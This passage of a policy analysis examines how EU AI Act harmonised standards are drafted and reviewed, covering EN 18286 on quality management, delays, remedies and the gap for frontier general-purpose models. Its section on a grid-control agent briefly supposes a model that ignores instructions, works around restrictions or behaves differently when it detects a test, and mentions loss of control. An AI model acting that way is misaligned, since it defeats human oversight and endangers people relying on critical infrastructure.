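European Commission officials have no vote in JTC 21 and write none of its text. But the Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard, and an uncited standard gives companies no legal advantage, so drafters had good reason to listen to the Commission. It agreed with the safety nonprofits on the most basic choice, that the standards should protect people rather than organisations. Its rules for reviewing standards were less favourable to anyone hoping to regulate how AI companies run themselves.

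### What officials look for

In February 2026 the Commission had seven officials registered as "European Counsellors" in JTC 21. Part of their job is to catch faults that would otherwise lead to a standard being refused at the end of the process. The Commission told the Ombudsman that such late refusals were common when it relied on outside consultants. For the AI Act, its AI Office and Joint Research Centre will assess the standards instead, using the checklist written for the consultants. The Commission had agreed the checklist's criteria with CEN and CENELEC.

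The table pairs five of the checklist's demands with their likely effects on a safety group's proposals. The effects are inferences.

| The checklist's demand | Likely help | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements fit EU law | Keeps the focus on harm to people | Offers no support for concerns outside the Act |
| No interpretation or unsuitable repetition of the law | Drafters have to add technical content | Makes it risky to define how much interference with a right is acceptable |
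| No room for arbitrary choices | Providers cannot simply pick convenient safeguards | Makes open-ended duties, such as looking for unknown dangers, harder to write |
| Reproducible tests that fit the legal requirement | Outsiders can check the results | Experimental safety tests may not qualify |
| Requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources | A company cannot pass on the strength of its procedures alone | Leaves less room for rules on staffing, independent review or safety culture |

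The last demand conflicts most directly with ideas common in AI safety. Suppose a nonprofit proposes that someone outside the product team must approve each release of a hiring program. An official applying the checklist would prefer a rule about the program to this rule about the company, for example that the program's rejection rate for qualified disabled applicants in a specified test may not exceed the rate for other qualified applicants by more than a stated margin.

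The product rule is easier to verify and harder to satisfy with paperwork. However, it catches only failures that someone has thought to test for, while an independent reviewer might notice others. The product rule may well be enough for familiar software, but a safety group would want both for systems whose failures are poorly understood.

Article 17 of the Act is about the company, so officials could not apply this demand strictly to the quality management standard. The standard's draft has whole clauses on resources and competence.

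### The review of February 2025

About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards in February 2025, two months before the original deadline. According to the Commission, the main problems concerned the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

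The Commission did not say whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed. They were more likely too vague, because the Joint Research Centre had asked the year before for clear requirements that others could verify. Pressure for more specific requirements would have helped safety nonprofits, but the Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as a standard reflects the law and the drafters follow the required procedure. An official could object that a clause left the provider too much choice, but could not dictate a number to replace it.

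The best place to look for an effect is the risk management draft, which still let providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk fifteen months after the review. Officials may have decided that requiring "objective" criteria was enough, or they may be leaving the issue for the final assessment. If they cite the standard with this rule unchanged, the demand for no arbitrary choices will have had little effect on the issue that matters most to safety groups.

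### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission had its clearest effect before JTC 21 started its own quality management standard. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Adopting it would have saved the committee much work, and companies that already followed it would have had little to change.

In May 2024 the AI Office indicated that the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fully match the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith, who edited its European replacement. The European Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17, finding "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the idea of risk and the purpose of the management system. Smith adds that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, which the European standard could not allow.

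This was a good result for safety nonprofits, but the Commission based its decision on the law, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofits influenced it. The break was also only partial. Several clauses of the European draft adapt text from ISO/IEC 42001, one copies it exactly, and an annex shows how the two documents correspond. A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system can therefore reuse part of it.

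### EN 18286, from draft to citation

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard to have completed the whole process.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | JTC 21's project approved |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry |
| 20 February to 20 April 2026 | Public comments on the German and English edition |
| 11 June 2026 | Approval vote closes |
| 24 July 2026 | BSI publishes the British edition |
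| 14 October 2026 | Standard applies after citation in the Official Journal |

The October dates refer to the first harmonised standard's citation in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert links 14 October to the journal's publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. The European Parliament's research service gives October as the standard's publication date, which fits the citation better than the July release.

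None of the three mentions a restriction. Any restriction would be in the decision itself. A provider should also check there how the citation treats Article 17, because the wording of Article 40(1) leaves Article 17's position uncertain.

The Enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring program that satisfies employers could therefore be of poor quality if it discriminates.

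Much of the draft deals with assigning responsibility and keeping evidence. Senior managers must assign responsibility for ensuring that risk management covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and a specific role must approve the risk control measures. The provider must write test plans that set pass thresholds and cover both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must use its quality system to control bought-in models, data and other components. After release, it must monitor for new risks and, where relevant, consider how its AI system interacts with others.

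The draft also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities within two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten if someone has died and fifteen in other cases. If an investigation finds that the quality system was inadequate, the provider must review it.

Several of the provisions closest to nonprofits' concerns are optional:

| Subject | Wording in the Enquiry draft | Effect |
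|---|---|---|
| Consulting people about fundamental rights | The provider "should consider" it | Recommendation |
| Environmental impacts | The provider "should" set up processes to find and reduce them | Recommendation |
| Confidential channel for reporting concerns | The provider "can" create one | Option |
| Using the risk management standard | It "can be used", in whole or in part | Option |

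The draft describes a good reporting channel in detail, with anonymity and protection from reprisals, but does not require providers to have one. This is a missed opportunity for safety, because employees may be the first to learn that a company has ignored a dangerous test result. A requirement might have been hard to defend in the Commission's review, because Article 17 does not list such a channel among the parts of a quality management system.

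Annex A, on consultation, goes further than the main text. It recommends involving affected people from the start and consulting them on, among other things, the criteria for acceptable risk. That would partly answer the objection that companies set their own limits, but the annex is only informative.

### What nonprofits did in EN 18286

ANEC, the consumer organisation, contributed "from the beginning" and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The announcement does not link ANEC to any particular clause.

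An example in the Enquiry version is a better clue to the influence of ETUC, which had commented on an earlier draft. The example concerns AI for recruiting or managing workers, and it describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential". ETUC had the opportunity to propose this and an obvious interest in doing so, though nobody has publicly confirmed that it did. The example imposes no requirement, and under the rule above it the provider only has to consider consultation.

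Children's rights also appear in a note on severity, taken from the risk management draft, under which providers should consider whether the people whose rights are at risk are under 18. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns on this issue, was active in the committee, but other members could easily have suggested the note.

SaferAI works in the group that wrote EN 18286, but no public source credits it with any part of the text. At least the scope of the standard changed after the Enquiry. iTeh's *prEN 18286* shows that the draft covered the "improvement" of a quality management system. The abstract of the final standard on StandICT.eu omits that word and names providers of high-risk systems as the main intended users. These changes are modest, and the public descriptions do not show whether the group strengthened any of the optional provisions.

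### Why the standards were late

The Commission set an unrealistic timetable. It allowed 23 months for the first set of standards, while a European standard takes six years on average, according to figures reported with the October 2026 reform proposal. It also requested the standards before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the law. The quality management project was not approved until October 2024, 17 months after the request and six months before the deadline.

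Uncertainty over ISO/IEC 42001 probably caused part of that lost time. Writing a competing standard made little sense while the international one might still serve, and the project began five months after the AI Office signalled that it would not. The shortage of experts, the large number of comments and the redrafting that the Commission requested caused further delays. The Commission therefore caused some of the delay it complained about, though its insistence on changes may have prevented worse standards.

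Haste also affected the content, leading to the removal of the risk catalogue. The committee revised EN 18286 after the Enquiry and held the vote instead of using the October 2025 shortcut. The standard still came out six months before the January 2027 date forecast in its catalogue entry.

Its Enquiry draft nevertheless shows signs of haste, though the mistakes are easy to fix. One clause cites "prEN 18288", evidently a typo for prEN 18228, and another refers to a section 4.6 that does not exist.

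The mismatch with the risk management standard, prEN 18228, is more serious. The quality management draft takes its definition of harm from an early version of that standard, before the committee removed damage to property and the environment from the definition. If the final quality management standard, EN 18286, kept the old definition, a company following both standards would have to count such damage as harm in its complaints procedure but could leave it out of its risk analysis. The draft also refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for advice on testing accuracy, but that standard no longer covers the topic.

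In February 2025, the Commission identified the poor fit between the standards as a weakness. Publishing them one at a time makes this weakness harder to correct, because the first standard is already in use when the others change. EN 18286 could be published first because it has no normative references, so a provider can follow it without applying any other standard. But it therefore leaves most of the technical detail to unfinished documents.

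### What the extra time did

On 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the European Parliament and Council published the amendment that postponed them. BSI released EN 18286 on the same day. The committee therefore wrote that standard almost entirely under the old deadline, and only later standards could benefit from the new dates.

There is some evidence that the Commission and the deadlines affected the texts. The work on accuracy and robustness restarted as two new projects on 4 August, eleven days after the amendment appeared. A committee still facing an August 2026 deadline might have released the existing text instead. But the Commission's review could equally have forced the restart.

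EN 18286 gives a rough guide to how long citation of the remaining standards may take. About 12 weeks passed between its British publication and 14 October. If the risk management standard is published on 30 March 2027 as forecast and moves at the same speed, companies could rely on it from about 20 June, more than five months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. The logging standard, forecast for 30 May, would follow around 20 August. These estimates are optimistic because risk management is more contentious. Companies also need more than a few months to redesign a product.

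The delay also does harm that better standards can't undo. The rules mostly don't apply to systems already on the market, so a hiring program released in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from its first day. A safety group might reasonably have preferred a mediocre standard in 2026, especially if it doubted that another 16 months would produce strict limits on risk.

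### If a finished standard is too weak

There are three ways to stop or replace a standard after CEN and CENELEC deliver it, but a nonprofit cannot start any of them by itself.

| Remedy | Who can start it | What a nonprofit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cite | Commission | Send officials evidence of where the text falls short |
| Common specifications | Commission | Argue that the standards are missing or inadequate |
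| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | Persuade a government or members of Parliament |

The Commission's simplest option is to refuse a standard, and a nonprofit can influence that decision beforehand by showing that a clause fails the Commission's checklist. For instance, it could object that a clause lets providers choose any limit they like, because the checklist doesn't allow arbitrary choices. But refusing becomes harder as the deadline approaches. If the Commission rejected the risk management standard in autumn 2027, thousands of companies could face the new duties within weeks and have no standard to follow.

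The Commission can write its own substitute rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. As adopted in 2024, Article 41 allows them if the standards are late or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, among other grounds. It also requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum that includes civil society. This route could suit nonprofits, because they would have to persuade public officials instead of a committee with many company experts. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to use common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the delivered standards inadequate.

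A formal objection has to argue that a standard does not "entirely satisfy" the legal requirements it is meant to cover, not just that a stricter text was possible. If Parliament objected to the rule on acceptable risk, for example, the Commission could withdraw the presumption of conformity for that clause and leave the rest of the standard in place. But the Commission would be judging its own earlier decision, so an objection probably needs new evidence, such as a harmful product whose maker had followed the standard.

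### The proposed reform

Under the Commission's October 2026 proposal, lists of participants would be published and harmonised standards would be free to access. The proposal would give nonprofits more information about the process but, as far as its published summaries show, little more power in it.

According to EUbusiness, one of the reform's main aims is to speed up standards work. Nonprofits would then have fewer years of salary and travel to fund, but a lone expert could have less time for each draft, which was already a problem in JTC 21. Small groups could find the faster process harder to influence unless they get money for experts or a stronger right to have their comments considered.

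## Do these standards reach the most capable general-purpose models?

JTC 21's standards affect a general-purpose model only indirectly, when a company builds the model into a high-risk system. All ten subjects in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) come from the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duties of model providers are in Chapter V, which no European standard covers yet.

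Chapter V requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

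According to ETUC, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the systemic risks include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed, sets out how they can do so. The standard that SaferAI's James Gealy helps to lead therefore largely does not cover loss of control, the danger that worries many AI safety groups most.

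### One model in three products

Suppose a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and sells access to it. A second company uses the model in a tool that ranks job applicants, and a third uses it to build an agent that operates switches in a regional power grid.

| Product | Rules for the model's maker | Rules for the product's maker | What the product's maker can learn about the model |
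|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold by itself | Chapter V, with the Code of Practice as a guide | No separate product | Everything, because it made the model |
| Recruitment tool | Same | High-risk requirements; harmonised standards once cited | Basic documentation, whatever the contract provides, published safety reports and its own test results |
| Grid agent | Same | Same, if the agent is a safety component | Same, though its own tests are less informative |

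When the company sells only the model, Article 9 and the risk management draft don't apply, because it has not supplied a system for a high-risk use. Article 53 still requires it to give customers who plan to build on the model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, though the company may protect its trade secrets.

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include results of safety evaluations, which belong to a separate file that the AI Office can request. A customer could argue that it needs those results to understand the model's limits, but the Act does not settle that argument.

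Article 25 also gives the maker of the recruitment tool the right to a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. An open-source licence exempts most components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. The right probably starts only in December 2027, along with the tool maker's own duties, because Article 25 is part of the high-risk chapter. A small recruitment firm will also have little bargaining power against a frontier developer.

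The firm can make up for some of what the supplier withholds by running its own tests. It could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether they mention a disability. Suppose the mention lowers an applicant's rank in 60 pairs and raises it in 55. Two months later the supplier updates the model, and when the firm repeats the test, the figures are 140 and 50. The firm knows that its tool has become unfair and can stop using the new version, but it may never learn what the supplier changed.

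An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. If the chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, Article 25 does not require the maker to hand over documentation. The employer would then have very little information to help it meet its duties as a provider.

Public employers will also have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a template until 15 January 2027. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, so the grid agent's operator would not have to do this assessment.

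The grid agent is a harder case. Its maker can simulate storms and faulty sensors, but also needs to know whether the underlying model sometimes ignores instructions, works around restrictions or behaves differently when it detects a test. The model's maker is better placed to investigate this. If it follows the Code, it must report its findings on loss of control to the AI Office. The agent's maker is assured of a public summary at most, and the Code requires one only where it is needed to deal with systemic risk.

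Those findings may not apply to the grid anyway. A model that behaves well in a laboratory might act differently once it can operate real switches for weeks without interruption. The agent's maker has to cover that possibility in its own risk analysis but would have little basis for estimating the probability of harm. According to ETUC, JTC 21 is working on a project about applying risk management in critical digital infrastructure. That project may help companies in a neighbouring sector, but it would not give the agent's maker access to the model.

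### Severe risk under the Code of Practice

If providers of models with systemic risk sign the Code, they must assess at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Question | Code of Practice | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | The four named risks and any other systemic risks the provider identifies | Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights from one system |
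| What are the limits? | Measurable tiers, based on what the model can do | The provider's own objective criteria for acceptable risk |
| When may the provider proceed? | When the systemic risks are acceptable, during development as well as at release | When each remaining risk and the overall risk are acceptable |
| Who checks before release? | The provider and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators; it also reports to the AI Office | For most Annex III uses, only the provider |

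The tiers are the most important difference. For cyberattacks, a provider might define a lower tier as helping a skilled attacker work faster and a higher one as breaking into a power company's control network without expert help. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's capabilities, and the provider has to estimate when a model will reach it, so that it can prepare safeguards in advance.

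A capability tier avoids the problem the grid agent's maker had with probabilities. Nobody can say how often a new model will help cause a blackout, but evaluators can test whether it can break into a replica of a control network. But the test does not show how likely an attack is or how many people it would harm. The method in prEN 18228 is better suited to hazards with a long record, such as overloaded power lines.

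The Code also covers decisions during development. A provider that finds a risk unacceptable must act, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model, and can continue only after another assessment. This matters because a highly capable model could cause harm while its maker is still testing it, before a rule about placing products on the market would apply.

Companies choose their own limits under both texts. The Code has an advantage because a signatory must justify its tiers to the AI Office, though this helps only if the office has the staff and expertise to challenge a weak justification.

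The Code also regulates how companies organise themselves, which the Commission's checklist discourages harmonised standards from doing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the Code's commitment to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. A safety group that wanted rules like these had a much better chance of getting them into the Code than into JTC 21's standards.

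The rules on outside testing are still developing. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Has Europe begun standards for these models?

By early December 2026 the Commission had made no public request for standards on general-purpose models, although the Act provides for them. A provider whose model follows a cited harmonised standard would get a presumption of conformity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. The Commission must request standards for all the high-risk requirements, but for the general-purpose model duties in Chapter V it must do so only "as applicable", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 40*. That wording probably gives the Commission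 some choice about when to act.

The same provision orders work on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. None of the ten subjects in the current request concerns energy.

The Commission wants to test the Code first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030, and that new technology or changes in the law could make the standards less relevant. The 2030 date looks early, because if the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work took the current average of six years, the standard would appear in 2033.

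JTC 21 could not easily start such work by itself either. On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects outside the Commission's request. ETUC explained that the responsible working group must first finish dealing with the Enquiry comments on the standards already requested. Working Group 2, the most obvious group to write a standard on frontier risk, still has to complete its work on risk management and the conformity assessment draft. The committee's own guide to the AI Act standards is for providers of high-risk systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

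Several people from JTC 21 have publicly argued for standards on frontier risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), whose 24 authors include Siméon Campos of SaferAI and Koen Holtman of AI Standards Lab, compares international risk management standards with the safety frameworks that frontier developers write for themselves. It finds the existing standards systematic but often abstract, not designed for frontier AI and too slow to keep up with it. It recommends combining the rigour of the standards with the newer methods in company frameworks. The paper is the clearest public statement of what SaferAI's people want from standards, and it goes well beyond the Commission's request.

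Similar work has started in the United States. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, researchers and civil society to join a project on the most advanced general-purpose systems, including their possible use in creating cyber or biological threats. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, is running the project. If Europe waits until 2030, the American text could become the one that others copy.

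Other safety nonprofits have concentrated on enforcement. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code fully, with fines and removal from the market as the last steps. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Commission had by then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It did so under its powers over general-purpose models and did not need a technical standard.

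Safety groups also have reason to be wary of a harmonised standard, because it could be weaker than the Code it replaced. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance only "until a harmonised standard is published". The Code's independent chairs published several drafts for comment, and the Commission oversaw the process, whereas confidential working groups that decide by consensus would write the standard. Companies might welcome a standard because it would give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not.

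The Commission has one more option. The version of Article 41 on SpringLex (2024) allows it to write common specifications for general-purpose models too.

### SaferAI's work at ISO and IEC

International committees don't have this limit, and SaferAI works more directly on models there. Gealy edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, a technical specification for testing generative AI systems that take in text and produce text, such as chatbots and programs that summarise documents.

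Singapore proposed the project, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), and the responsible committee considered it at a meeting there in April 2026. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that the text builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and its starter kit for testing language models. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, also contributes. Other organisations have therefore done much to shape the text that Gealy edits.

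DIN gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. ISO lists it at stage 20.00, early in the process, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The draft is not public, but BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* reproduces the original proposal.

The specification will cover two testing methods, benchmarking and red-teaming. In benchmarking, a tester gives every system the same tasks and scores the answers against fixed criteria. In red-teaming, people or models keep adapting their prompts instead of using fixed tasks. According to the proposal, the specification will also give guidance on the strengths and limits of each method and on interpreting and documenting results.

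The aim is to make results comparable. Suppose one laboratory tries 200 prompts on a chatbot and gets 4 dangerous answers, while another tries 5,000 prompts on a rival product and gets 50. The rates are 2% and 1%, but the second laboratory may have used easier prompts. If both had documented how they chose their prompts and what they counted as dangerous, a buyer could judge whether the second product is safer.

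The specification will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so a company could run a very small test and describe it properly. The proposal also leaves out poisoned training data and other attacks that do not work through prompts. Because it focuses on text, it suits a chatbot but only partly fits the grid agent, whose most dangerous outputs are commands to switches. ETUC reported that the committee was planning to add concepts for AI agents to two of its basic standards in late 2025, so common terminology for such systems is still at an early stage.

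Gealy's other project could be broader. Z/Yen describes it as a "preliminary work item" on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Committees use such items to explore an idea before anyone formally proposes a standard, and many go no further. The project has no public number, scope or timetable, but its title includes models, which makes it the closest SaferAI has to a standards project on its main concern.

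### How an international text could come to Europe

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them in full, under agreements such as the one between CEN and ISO. JTC 21 uses several methods:

- **Adopting a finished text:** national bodies received ISO/IEC 42001 for a vote on direct adoption from November 2025 to February 2026, according to ETUC.
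- **Working in parallel:** ISO and IEC lead the drafting, and the text is registered as a European project at the same time. They are preparing their standard on evaluating language processing in this way.
- **Referring to it:** a European standard can require providers to apply an international one, as the logging draft does.

Adoption by CEN would not by itself give ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 any special legal effect. It is a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing, and CEN would normally adopt it as a European technical specification. Only a full European standard can become harmonised, and the Commission would first have to request one for general-purpose models.

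Referring to the specification in a European standard is a more realistic route. The specification builds on the language processing standard that JTC 21 is already following in parallel, so some of the committee's experts would know its methods. If the new European standard on accuracy or robustness referred to the specification, the maker of a recruitment tool might have to use those methods on the model inside its product. The standard would still not require this of the developer selling the model on its own.

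The Commission's October 2026 reform proposal could open another route. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions and let other standards organisations contribute.
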